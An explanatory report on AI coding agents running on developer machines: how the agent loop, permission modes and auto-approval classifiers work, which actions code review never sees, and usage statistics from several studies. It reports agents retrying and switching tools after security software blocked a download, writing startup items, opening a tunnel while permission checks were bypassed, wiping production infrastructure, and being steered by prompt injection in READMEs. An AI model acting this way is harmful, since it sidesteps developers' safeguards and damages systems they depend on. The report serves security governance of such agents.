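# AI coding agents on developer machines: what they do before code review, and how software teams govern them

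## What is a coding agent, and what can it do on a developer's machine?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as reading files, running commands and editing code to complete a task. The main products in late 2026 are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor. Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code and the open-source OpenCode work similarly. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through it, often on the programmer's own laptop or workstation (the developer machine), where it can use their files, credentials and access rights.

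### From suggesting code to running it

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes the first generation of coding assistants as tools that mainly answered questions or generated snippets. Code completion proposed a few lines at the cursor, which had no effect until the programmer accepted them, saved the file and ran it. An agent instead carries out a whole task by going back and forth between the model and the local development environment.

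The change took place largely in 2025. Copilot's agent mode was still a preview feature that March, and an administrator had to switch it on for business customers (GitHub, 2025). A setting let users stop the model from running tasks when it shouldn't. Command-line agents appeared over the same months. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) traced the release histories of five of them in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Claude Code had its first stable release in February 2025, Codex in April, Gemini CLI and OpenCode in June, and Qwen Code in July. By late August 2026 the five had put out 1,911 stable releases between them, so a description of any one product's settings goes out of date quickly.

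### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, and the other products follow the same pattern:

1. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, its own standing instructions, a list of available tools and some facts about the machine, such as the current folder.
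2. The model receives the prompt and returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is one step outside the model, such as one command, one file edit or one web request.
3. The program runs the tool call on the machine.
4. The program adds the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

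According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to "fix the failing tests" might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user does not have to name a file or a command. Bolin notes that on a longer task, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls after a single message before it hands control back to the user.

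The user's words are also a small part of what the model reads. Paixão and colleagues intercepted the first request that each release of the five agents sent to its model. In one request from Claude Code, the user's one-sentence prompt made up 0.03% of the total, and most of the rest was instructions and tool definitions that the agent had added. A longer prompt would make up a larger share, but few users see the rest of the request.

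The loop is simple. Ark, a small agent Valente wrote for teaching, has an 18-line loop and solved eight of ten test tasks. The difference between Ark and a commercial product that matters here is the list of tools. Ark's model can list files, read a file, search for text, run the project's tests, or finish by handing over a proposed change. Codex gives its model a shell tool. A shell command is a line of text that starts a program, as a person would type it into a terminal: `rm` deletes files, `curl` fetches something from the internet, and `git push` sends code to a server. With a shell tool, the model can request any of these commands.

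Because every result goes back into the prompt, the loop also allows prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in a file, web page or tool result as an instruction even though its user did not write it. A comment in a downloaded file becomes part of the same sequence of text as the user's request. Bolin explains that each message carries a role, such as "developer" or "user", which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The model still has to keep the parts distinct.

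### How code reaches other people

Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder whose full history is recorded by a tool such as git. A commit is one saved set of changes in that history. Commits stay on the developer's machine until someone pushes them to a shared copy, often on GitHub. To propose merging changes into the main version, the developer opens a pull request. In code review, colleagues read the changes in the pull request and approve or refuse them. Continuous integration automatically builds the project and runs its tests on a server, typically for every pull request, and many teams run their security scanners as part of it. An action before review is anything an agent does on the developer's machine before a pull request shows its changes to another person.

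Most projects also depend on other people's code. A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python, downloads this code as packages, along with any other packages they need. Some packages contain an install script, which runs on the machine during installation with the permissions of the person who started it. A single tool call by the agent, `npm install`, can therefore run code written by people nobody on the team has heard of.

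Teams steer agents with instruction files in the repository, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describe the project's conventions, its test commands and things to avoid. Paixão and colleagues describe the evidence on whether such files work as mixed. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows, so these files can't block an action.

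Agents can gain further tools from MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers. MCP is a common format for connecting models to outside services, such as a database, a calendar or a company's bug tracker. The limits on an agent's own commands may not apply to these tools. For example, Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

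### What the agent can reach

An operating system treats a command that a program issues under a person's account the same as one that person typed. An agent therefore has the user's rights unless something restricts it. Anthropic tells its users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

A coding agent on a programmer's laptop can reach much more than the current project, including the source code of other projects, keys to company servers, GitHub tokens, saved browser sessions and the login files that cloud providers' tools store in the home folder. A cloud provider's command-line tool uses whatever login it finds, so one short command can delete a remote database that a whole company depends on. The default rules in Anthropic's *Permission modes* illustrate the range of actions an agent could take. Unless the user has clearly authorised them, Claude Code's auto mode blocks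 actions including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to a domain's address records and `terraform destroy`, which tears down cloud infrastructure.

Some use of credentials is ordinary work, though. The same rules let the agent read a project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords and keys, and send each credential to the service it belongs to. Testing a payment feature, for example, requires the payment provider's test key, so a simple ban on touching secrets would be impractical.

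Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore files to an earlier state. These copies can't undo changes to databases, web services or deployments.

### Permission prompts and permission modes

Besides the sandbox, the main control is the permission prompt, in which the program asks the user to approve a tool call before it runs. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a guide to its editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), explains that approvals determine whether an action runs automatically or waits for confirmation, while sandboxing restricts what a terminal command can reach, even after the user has approved it.

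A typical Claude Code permission prompt shows the command, such as `npm test`, and offers up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no. Choosing "don't ask again" for a command saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository.

The permission mode determines which tool calls trigger a permission prompt. Names and details vary by vendor, but there are four basic settings.

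| Permission mode | In Claude Code | Nearest setting in Codex | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call needs approval | Manual | Read-only sandbox, approval on request | A decision on each edit, each command that could change something and each network request |
| Calls off an allow list need approval | Accept edits, or Manual with allow rules | Auto preset | A decision on whatever falls outside the list or the project folder |
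| A classifier judges the calls | Auto mode | Auto-review | The wording of the task, and a look at what the classifier refused |
| No call needs approval | bypassPermissions | Full access | Interrupting the run, and checking the result |

Even in Manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, without a prompt. An allow list can cover specific commands or locations. The accept-edits setting lets Claude Code change files in the project folder and run a few file commands there, including `rm`, without asking. Codex's Auto preset lets the agent read, edit and run commands within the workspace. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent must still get approval to edit files outside the workspace or run commands that need the network.

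In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, approves or refuses actions in place of the user. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, then allows reading and most edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier, mostly shell commands and network requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the requested tool calls. It does not see the agent's own prose or the results of earlier calls, so neither the agent's justifications nor text planted in a web page can directly influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. The classifier's default rules allow the agent to install packages already listed in the project's files, which also allows any install scripts the package manager runs.

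When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code still prompted users by default before running commands or changing files. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, though users and administrators can choose another mode. Codex has a narrower counterpart, a reviewer agent that checks only requests that would have needed approval anyway, such as those to leave the sandbox. By default, those requests go to the user instead.

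The effect of turning off approval prompts depends on the tool and its settings. Codex users can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, or turn off both with an option also called `--yolo`. In Claude Code, bypassPermissions removes nearly all prompts, with exceptions such as a command recognised as deleting the home folder, and Anthropic tells users to reserve it for isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines. For Copilot in VS Code, GitHub (2026) lists the levels Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* explains that under Bypass Approvals the agent still stops when it has a question only the user can settle, while under Autopilot it continues until the task is complete. Techzine's *VS Code 1.124* reports that this version enabled Autopilot by default for all users. Microsoft's guide names Default Approvals as the default mode,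 so the change probably made Autopilot available to everyone without making it the starting mode.

Product descriptions tend to lag behind these options. GitHub describes Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, as asking for explicit permission before every action, but according to its April 2026 release notes, GitHub has extended Bypass Approvals and Autopilot to Copilot CLI sessions.

### Local agents, cloud agents and agents in continuous integration

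The same loop can run on other machines, often under the same brand name. Codex comes as a command-line program, an editor extension and Codex cloud, which runs in isolated containers that OpenAI manages. In Codex cloud, a setup phase has network access and any secrets the customer has configured. OpenAI's system removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent runs offline unless the customer enables internet access. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* makes the same distinction between local and cloud agents within Copilot. Agent mode in the editor changes files directly in the local environment. The cloud agent takes on tasks from GitHub issues or chat, works in an environment on GitHub's side, makes its changes on a branch (a separate line of commits) and can open a pull request.

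Agents also run inside continuous integration, where an automated pipeline starts them and nobody is present to approve their actions. The usual solution is to deny any action that would otherwise prompt for approval. Claude Code's dontAsk setting does this, and OpenAI suggests a read-only sandbox with approvals switched off. An agent in a pipeline can reach the secrets the team has given the pipeline, which may be powerful, but not a developer's home folder.

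Claude Code, Codex on the command line, Copilot's agent mode and Cursor differ in price, design and default settings, but in all of them a model's output can start a process on a machine that holds a person's credentials. That ability puts them in one class, whether the agent runs in a terminal or an editor, and whatever its permission mode, which determines who approves a process before it starts. Code completion is outside the class because its output stays text until a person runs it. Codex cloud and Copilot's cloud agent are also outside it because their processes start on the vendor's side. Ark is simpler, but it belongs to the class when it runs on a developer machine. Its model cannot write a shell command, but it can start the project's tests, which run with the rights of whoever launched Ark.

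## Which of its actions does code review never see?

A reviewer reads a diff, the list of lines that differ between the project's main version and the proposed one. The diff doesn't show anything an agent did without changing a file in the repository, or any change the agent later reversed.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent running on their laptop to make an online shop show prices in each customer's currency. The shop is a JavaScript project the programmer hasn't worked on before.

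A pull request doesn't show an agent's first two steps, cloning the project and reading its README. Cloning copies the project's files and history into a new folder, which can include settings for coding agents. If the user trusts the folder, those settings can start commands through hooks, which Datadog Security Labs describes as actions that run at defined points in an agent's life cycle. The README explains the project and how to set it up. Reading it changes nothing on disk, but it sends the text to the company that runs the model. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists README files in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* among the texts that can become instructions when an agent reads them.

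`npm install` comes next and downloads the project's packages into a folder that git usually ignores. Until recently, every package could run an install script at this point, including packages that only other packages needed, as *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) explains. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, blocks these scripts unless the project allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) adds that the block covers packages that compile native code during installation, so projects that use them must approve them. In *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), GitHub, which runs npm, tells developers to commit the list of approvals in `package.json`, so that a new approval appears in the diff. A script that the project approved months ago runs on the laptop without adding a line to the pull request. Tools that someone installs for the whole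 machine, or runs once with `npx`, have no project file to hold an approval, so npm's documentation points users to a command-line option or a personal setting.

The agent runs the tests to check that everything works. This executes the project's code and the code of the packages it loads, so a malicious package can still act even if its install script was blocked. In this project, the tests also write sample orders to a database on the laptop. The pull request does not show the test run or the database writes.

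To try the exchange-rate service, the agent opens the `.env` file and reads the company's key. Git ignores this file in most projects, but OWASP points out that a `.gitignore` entry doesn't stop an agent from reading it. The key is now in the prompt and goes to the model's provider with each later request. The agent then calls the service with `curl`. The service logs the call under the company's account and may charge for it. The pull request will contain the code that calls the service, but no record of this test call or of the agent reading the key.

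The agent then edits four source files and one test file. It also adds a line to the terminal's startup file, in the programmer's home folder, that makes the key available to every new terminal window. The pull request will show the changes to the source and test files but not the change to the startup file.

The agent has also discarded two attempts. The first added a currency package, and the second changed the structure of the local database. A diff compares only the end of the work with the beginning, so it does not show the package, even though the package's code has already run on the laptop. The database keeps its new structure, and the copies of files that Claude Code saves cannot restore the old one. Anthropic notes that these copies also do not cover files changed by shell commands.

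Developers often discard code that agents write. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers and found that only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote ended up in a commit. People deleted another 29.8% before committing. The developers had all chosen to publish their session logs, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code, so these shares may be different inside companies. The study did not cover what the discarded attempts left behind on the machines.

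Finally, the agent commits the five files, pushes them to GitHub with the programmer's credentials, and opens the pull request. A colleague who reads every line will see how the shop converts prices, but no sign of the altered startup file or the discarded package.

Security software has recorded both attempted and completed changes of this kind on real machines. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers a week of June 2026 data from Sophos customers' Windows computers. On one of them, Cursor tried to write a script into the Windows startup folder, where it would have run at every login, but Sophos' software blocked it. Elastic, another security company, examined a Mac on which shell commands under Claude Code installed login items in July 2026 and opened a tunnel, a connection that makes a program on the laptop reachable from the internet. The session included an option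 that bypasses permission checks.

| Action | Effect outside the repository | Visible in the diff | Control that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An install script runs | Anything the user's account can do | A new approval in `package.json`, but not what the script did | The package manager's script blocking; security software on the machine |
| The agent reads a key or login file | The secret goes to the model's provider | No | A rule that denies the agent the file |
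| The agent makes a network request | Data leaves the machine, or a remote service acts on the request | No | A permission prompt; a sandbox or firewall that limits addresses |
| The agent edits a file outside the project | Startup files, login items or other projects change | No | A sandbox; security software on the machine |
| The agent's own settings change | Later sessions may ask for fewer approvals or run new hooks | Only if the settings file is in the repository | Settings that an administrator fixes |
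| A command changes a database or cloud account | Data or servers change or disappear | No, unless the project also stores the script that did it | Credentials with narrower rights; the provider's log |
| The agent discards an attempt | Packages have run, and databases may have changed | No | The agent's session log |
| The agent edits a project file | None until someone runs the code | Yes | Code review and scanners |

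Changes to a cloud account can do the most damage. Software Mansion, a software company, lists a March 2026 report by Alexey Grigorev of an agent that wiped production infrastructure with one Terraform command.

### Why the checks at the repository come too late

Most teams require some combination of human review, continuous-integration tests, secret scanning and dependency scanning. On GitHub, an administrator can require one or more approvals before anyone merges a pull request into a protected branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub records the state of the diff when a reviewer approves it, and a team can have the approval cancelled if the diff later changes. The approval therefore covers the changed lines but not how the agent produced them.

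Administrators can also require continuous-integration tests to pass before a merge. These tests start from the committed files, so they help catch code that works only on its author's laptop, but the altered startup file and database in the example do not affect the result.

According to GitHub's *Secret scanning*, the tool searches the whole git history on every branch, along with the text of issues and pull requests, so it can find a key that someone committed. It would miss the exchange-rate key in the example, which never entered git and went to places GitHub does not scan. Microsoft says push protection acts a little earlier by blocking commits that contain known secrets, so it would miss this key too. GitHub advises people to replace a leaked key immediately, but they can do that only if someone knows about the leak.

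Dependency scanning compares the package lists in a pull request with those in the main version and reports known vulnerabilities. GitHub's *Dependency review* describes this as a way to catch insecure packages "before you introduce them to your environment". That holds for the shared code and the servers that run it, but the package has already been on the developer's laptop for hours or days. The scan also catches only packages that someone has already identified as dangerous. Because problems take time to surface, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has since July 2026 waited until a new release is at least three days old before proposing it. This delay does not apply when an agent installs a package directly.

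GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) describes scans of code, dependencies and secrets that run before an agent such as Claude or Codex finalises its pull request, so the agent can fix what they find. The scans apply to agents that work directly in GitHub repositories, and they examine the code the agents produce.

Codacy's *Teams Built Quality And Security Infrastructure Around The Repository* argues that a scanner in the pipeline is "evaluating an artifact rather than a process". Codacy sells a tool that checks agents' work on the developer's machine, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but GitHub's descriptions of its checks support it. Codacy recommends scanning at commit time, which would find a hard-coded password sooner but would miss a credential read or a `curl` request, because neither leaves changed lines to scan. It also recommends hooks that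 intercept an agent's action before it runs, which could stop both the read and the request.

Repository checks act in time for shared code, since nothing reaches the main version until they pass. Reviewers can still miss visible changes. Agents often edit tests, package lists and pipeline settings that have little to do with the request. OWASP calls overlooking these edits the most common review failure with coding agents, though it gives no figures. Large lock files, which record the exact version of every package, are easy to miss because GitHub does not show their line-by-line diff by default, according to GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request*.

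### The Chaser Systems test

Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* reports what seven agents sent over the network while they worked: Junie, Gemini CLI, Codex, Claude Code, Zed, Copilot in VS Code, and Cursor. Lucas Pye ran the tests for the company between July and September 2025. He put each agent in a restricted environment on a laptop and routed its traffic through mitmproxy, a program that decrypts and records web traffic.

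Pye asked each agent to explore the same small Flappy Bird game in Python and add a high-score table that used a local database, with the password in a file called `.envrc`. He also tried code completion where the product offered it, then asked the agent to commit and push its work. Finally, he tested the agent's limits with three requests: to run the tests and upload the report to a public file-sharing site, to name the identity behind the machine's default Amazon cloud credentials, and to list the contents of the credentials file, which was outside the project folder.

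All seven agents uploaded the report. Five of them also read the credentials file and found the cloud identity. Junie, Claude Code and Cursor read the file after the user confirmed, while Zed and Codex, which was running in its default sandbox, read it without asking. Gemini CLI refused to read files outside its folder or to run Amazon's command-line tool, and Copilot replied that it could not help with either credential request. The commit came before these three requests, so a pull request from that commit would not have shown any of them.

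The agents also sent a lot of data during ordinary work. Most of them attached the entire conversation to each request, so a file that an agent had read once could leave the laptop many times. Most of Claude Code's requests were 200 to 300 kilobytes. Cursor uploaded project files for background processing, and Copilot kept contacting telemetry addresses after Pye had turned telemetry off.

Pye explicitly asked for the upload and the credentials, so his test shows what the agents would do on request but not how often they do such things unasked. He used old versions, Claude Code 1.0.85 and Codex 0.9.0, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and the refusals and confirmation prompts he recorded may not match current products. In particular, Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default. Chaser Systems also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a firewall that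 can block this kind of traffic. Still, the recordings are direct evidence of what left the laptop, and they do not rely on the vendors' descriptions of their own products.

### Have developers always done this?

Programmers were running unreviewed commands long before coding agents existed. They cloned strangers' projects, pasted installation commands from README files into a terminal and ran them with their full permissions. Before version 12, npm ran install scripts by default for anyone who typed `npm install`, and the new default applies to people and agents alike. Code review was meant to protect the shared code, and teams accepted that they could not see everything that happened on each other's laptops. On this view, it makes no difference that an agent now runs the commands.

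The objection is right about the diff, since a person could have caused every effect in the table. If agents need new controls, it must be because they work differently from people. The possible reasons are their speed, their ability to run unattended, logs that don't record whether an agent or a person acted, and the way they treat untrusted text as instructions. Only the last is a difference in kind rather than degree.

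Because agents act quickly, they can do more before anyone reacts. In one case from the Sophos data, Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official website with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. Sophos's software blocked the command, and Codex tried a variation one second later. About ten minutes later, after more blocked attempts, it switched to a different tool within three seconds. A determined person could have tried the same commands, but more slowly. More than 45% of the agents' tool calls in the SWE-chat data were shell commands, so an agent has many chances to do something similar.

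Scheduled scripts have run unattended for decades. But a script repeats steps that someone wrote down, whereas an agent chooses its next step as it goes. A turn is the work an agent does after a single user message. Baumann and colleagues found that the longest 0.1% of turns lasted almost an hour or more. Most turns were far shorter, and users interrupted 4.5% of all turns. An agent differs greatly from a script when nobody is at the keyboard, but less so when a developer watches the agent and stops it.

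Some logs can show that an agent ran a command. Security software on a laptop can record which program started another, which is how Sophos and Elastic traced commands back to Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. A cloud provider's log may show only the developer's credentials, but that was already true of commands from the developer's scripts. It has become harder to tell what the activity was for. In the Sophos data, 56.2% of the blocked activity under agents, counted by machine, fell under rules against stealing credentials. Much of this seems to have been harmless. For example, one popular add-on for agents decrypts stored browser data to automate a browser session. Elastic's analysts could not determine what the tunnel on the Mac was for. Someone might have been using it to manage a dashboard remotely with an agent's help, or for something more serious.

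A developer who reads a README still decides whether to follow its instructions. Prompt injection can take that decision away, because a model can respond to a file it has just read by issuing a command. Datadog describes fake recruiters who persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, but those attackers had to convince a person who could at least see what the project's pages said. OWASP warns that documentation can contain instructions that human readers can't see but an agent will still process.

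GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* lists prompt injection among the threats to a workstation where agents run without isolation. Developers who run commands themselves choose each one or at least start the script that contains it. An agent can run a command because it followed an instruction in a file someone else wrote, and if the permission mode does not require approval, the developer may never see that command.

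## How many actions do coding agents take before review?

The median session with a coding agent contains 13 tool calls in one large study and 25 in a smaller one. Averages are higher, from about 44 to about 110, because a few sessions contain hundreds or thousands of calls. Each study covers only one vendor's users or one group of developers. The counts include some calls made after review begins, such as those an agent makes to answer a colleague's comments on an open pull request.

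### Tool calls in a session

Microsoft has by far the largest sample. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed usage records from Copilot's coding agent in VS Code and Visual Studio for the first week of June 2026. The sample, from US regions, covered 3.2 million users, 13.5 million sessions and 774.7 million tool calls. That is about 240 calls per user in one week, and the true figure is higher if the sampling left out some of a user's sessions. The records include each tool's name and whether the call succeeded, but not its arguments, so they can show that an agent ran a command but not which one.

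The median session had three messages from the user and 13 tool calls, and lasted 4.2 minutes. The mean was 43.6 calls. A quarter of sessions had about 46 calls or more, and a tenth had more than 111. In 7.8% of sessions, the conversation grew so long that the program had to shorten it to stay within the model's limit. Those sessions accounted for 38.9% of all tool calls.

The Microsoft paper's totals for calls and sessions give an average of 57 calls per session, but its daily averages range from 23 to 34. This could be because some of its statistics use a smaller subsample, and because a daily average may split a session that runs past midnight. The median is less sensitive to such choices, so it better describes an ordinary session.

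*TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, followed far fewer users over a longer period. It collected the logs that Claude Code and Codex saved on the machines of 43 developers during their daily research work between September 2025 and June 2026. The 4,265 sessions contained 432,510 tool calls, with a median of 25 and an average of 101.4 per session. At least half of the sessions consisted of a single request. The longest 1% had at least 1,438 tool calls.

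In that group, Claude Code averaged about 53 calls per session and Codex about 183. Codex's average is higher partly because it makes a separate call when it waits for a running command or interrupts it. These calls were 21.7% of its total, and without them it would still average about 143. The developers may also have given Codex longer jobs, so the gap doesn't show that Codex needs more steps for the same task.

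The average is similar in SWE-chat, the collection of published session logs from open-source developers. Its snapshot of 4 September 2026 has about 18,000 sessions, 2.0 million tool calls and 54,900 checkpoints, according to Baumann and colleagues' project website. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the session log linked to a commit. That averages about 110 tool calls per session, 36 per checkpoint and 9 per user message.

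These ratios can change quickly. The website lists how much each total has grown since the first release in April 2026. Subtracting that growth leaves about 6,000 sessions and 300,000 tool calls in April, or roughly 50 calls per session. That average doubled in five months, while the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The share of agent-written code that reached a commit rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Agents may have changed over this period, but the group of people whose work the dataset records also changed.

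Baumann and colleagues list several biases in the dataset. The developers all volunteered their logs, worked on public projects, and had installed Entire, a tool that records agent sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire's makers. The dataset also leaves out sessions that developers abandoned without committing anything. These could be short false starts or long failures, so it is unclear whether including them would raise or lower the average.

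GitHub's servers provide a larger set of complete logs. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 runs of cloud agents on public repositories with at least ten stars, from May 2025 to September 2026. Nearly all were runs of Copilot's cloud agent. The logs contain 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 for each run with a log. The paper calls each run a session, but a new comment from the developer starts a new run, so a run is closer to what the other studies call a turn. Per task, the average is about 78 calls, across 363,624 tasks. None of these calls ran on a developer machine, but the logs include failed runs and did not depend on volunteers.

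| Study | Population and period | Tool calls counted | Calls per session | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot users in VS Code and Visual Studio, US, first week of June 2026 | 774.7 million | Median 13, mean 43.6 | One vendor and one week |
| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | 432,510 | Median 25, mean 101.4 | Research work by a small group |
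| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source volunteers using several agents, to 4 September 2026 | 2.0 million | Mean about 110 | Opt-in, with abandoned work missing |
| Richards and colleagues | Cloud agents on public repositories, May 2025 to September 2026 | 28.5 million | Mean 45.6 per run, about 78 per task | Runs on GitHub's servers |

### Commands, reads and edits

The SWE-chat paper sorts its 1,996,558 tool calls by type. Shell commands make up 45.9%, file reads with a dedicated tool 14.7%, and searches for text or file names 8.4%. Edits to existing files make up 14.0% and writes of whole files 2.3%, so about one call in six uses a tool made for changing files. The true share of calls that change something is higher, because shell commands such as `sed`, `cp` and `mkdir` can also alter the disk.

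The shell commands break down further:

| Type of shell command | Share of all tool calls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Looking through and handling files | 12.3% | `cd`, `ls`, `cat`, `rm` |
| Git and GitHub | 10.5% | `git`, `gh` |
| Building, testing and running code | 5.9% | `python`, `npm`, `cargo`, `make` |
| Network tools | 1.6% | `curl`, `ssh`, `rsync` |
| Everything else | 15.7% | `sed`, `sleep`, `docker`, `gcloud` |

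Network calls are a small share of the total, but there were 31,556 of them, or nearly two per session on average. Some probably went to a test server on the developer's own laptop. Others, such as copying a file with `scp`, would have sent data to another machine. The category leaves out a lot of network traffic, because `git push` counts as a git command and a package download counts as a build command.

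Baumann and colleagues found that agents usually begin a turn by reading and searching, then move on to edits and build commands. The last call before the agent reports back is most often a git or GitHub command, such as a commit or a push, so the agent may have already pushed its changes by the time the user reads its summary.

The paper's breakdown has no separate row for package installs. It puts `npm`, `uv` and `cargo` in the build category with `python` and `make`, so that category's 5.9% includes test runs and compilation as well as installs. The figure could also leave out some installs, because the categories seem to follow the first word of each command, and `cd shop && npm install` would then count as a file command. The project's researchers extract the full shell commands from the logs, so someone could search them for installs.

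The share of an agent's tool calls that run commands depends partly on how its tools are set up. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, Claude Code used its shell tool for 47.0% of calls, its reading tool for 22.8% and its editing tool for 13.0%. Codex ran commands in 64.6% of calls and edited files in 8.3%. Codex has no separate tool for reading text files in these logs, so it presumably reads them with shell commands. Its higher command share therefore doesn't mean it did more to the machines it ran on than Claude Code did. The cloud agents on GitHub used file operations for 39.9% of calls and the shell for 37.4%.

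Liu and colleagues grouped Copilot turns on developer machines by the kind of work the agent did. Long stretches of reading code made up 30.5% of turns, cycles of reading, editing and building made up 19.0%, and turns that mostly ran terminal commands made up 8.1%. The agent used no tools in 20.2% of turns. In another 9.1%, tools failed repeatedly and the agent tried again. The median turn of this type had 36 model calls and 34 batches of tool calls, so a high count can mean that the agent was stuck. A failed command may still have changed something before it stopped.

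Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the main attempt to rate actions by their consequences. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic had Claude judge each call, and 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

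That percentage can't be applied directly to laptops. The sample covers customer service, finance and other fields as well as coding, and it shows individual calls without the rest of the session. Anthropic notes that its sampling gives extra weight to work that takes many steps, which includes most coding. It also could not tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation. Reversibility is also hard to judge from a single call. For example, whether `rm -r data` is reversible depends on whether a backup exists, which the call doesn't show.

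The amount of work in a single tool call varies widely. One call might tick off an item on the agent's to-do list, run a script with a hundred steps, or run an `npm install` that brings in dozens of packages and runs their approved install scripts. An agent can also hand a task to a subagent, a second copy of the agent with its own instructions, which happened in 48% of Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat. A study's totals can change considerably depending on whether it includes the subagent's calls.

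### How long an agent works before it stops

A session can stay open for days while the programmer does other things. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, waiting for the programmer made up 92.3% of session time. Turn length is a better measure than session length of how long the agent works on its own.

Most turns are short. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed over several months. SWE-chat's median for Claude Code was about 20 seconds, while Zhu and colleagues recorded 38 seconds for Claude Code and Codex together. In Microsoft's Copilot data, the median was 63 seconds, but a few very long turns raised the average to more than six minutes.

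Anthropic focused on the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more limited work tasks.

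The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and that experienced users were also giving the agent bigger jobs. It calls turn length an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and several subagents working at once can do more in the same time.

Heavy users of agents may see long turns much more often. Among the 43 developers in the study by Zhu and colleagues, one request in a hundred took about 44 minutes or longer. Anthropic's longest turns were of similar length but made up only about one turn in a thousand. The comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues measured two products and included time spent waiting for approvals.

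Long turns don't always contain many actions. The agents in that study spent 2,783 hours working on requests and averaged about 2.6 tool calls per minute. At that rate, a 45-minute turn would contain more than 100 calls. But calls that ran for more than a minute made up 4% of the total and took 85% of all tool time, so an agent that works for 45 minutes may spend most of that time waiting for one slow test run. Short turns can also contain many calls. In the Microsoft data, one turn in ten had at least 21 tool calls, and 90% of turns ended within about six and a half minutes.

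### What commits and pull requests reveal

Researchers who can't see inside sessions often look for traces that agents leave in shared code. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), Khosravani and Mockus searched snapshots of more than 180 million repositories, taken from December 2024 to April 2026, for four kinds of trace: an account belonging to the agent, a phrase in the commit message, a suffix on the developer's name, and a settings file in the project. The agents they could identify were making over 320,000 commits a month by the last snapshot, up from about 75,000 in December 2024.

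The researchers call their total a lower bound. Their method cannot detect an agent that commits under its user's name and adds no label. In the December 2024 snapshot, 28,909 projects contained Cursor's settings file, but the researchers could not trace any commits to Cursor. By October 2025 they had found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, of which a search for Anthropic's account address alone would have found 28,154, or 3.3%.

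The mix of agents in the census's commits differed from that in AIDev, a separate collection of more than 900,000 pull requests opened by agents. Codex had the most pull requests in AIDev but almost no identifiable commits. Claude Code had many commits but very few pull requests, and counting only pull requests would have missed 79% of the projects where the census found Claude Code commits. This fits how people use the products, since a cloud agent opens its own pull request, while an agent on a laptop often leaves a commit that the developer later submits.

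According to *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on activity on its site, agents started over 40% of pull requests across GitHub in September 2026, about 110 million, compared with 17% in March. But in the logs that Richards and colleagues collected from public repositories, cloud agent runs peaked at about 3,000 a day in early April and fell to about 840 a day by September. If both figures are right, the growth came from private or little-known repositories, or from agents other than Copilot's.

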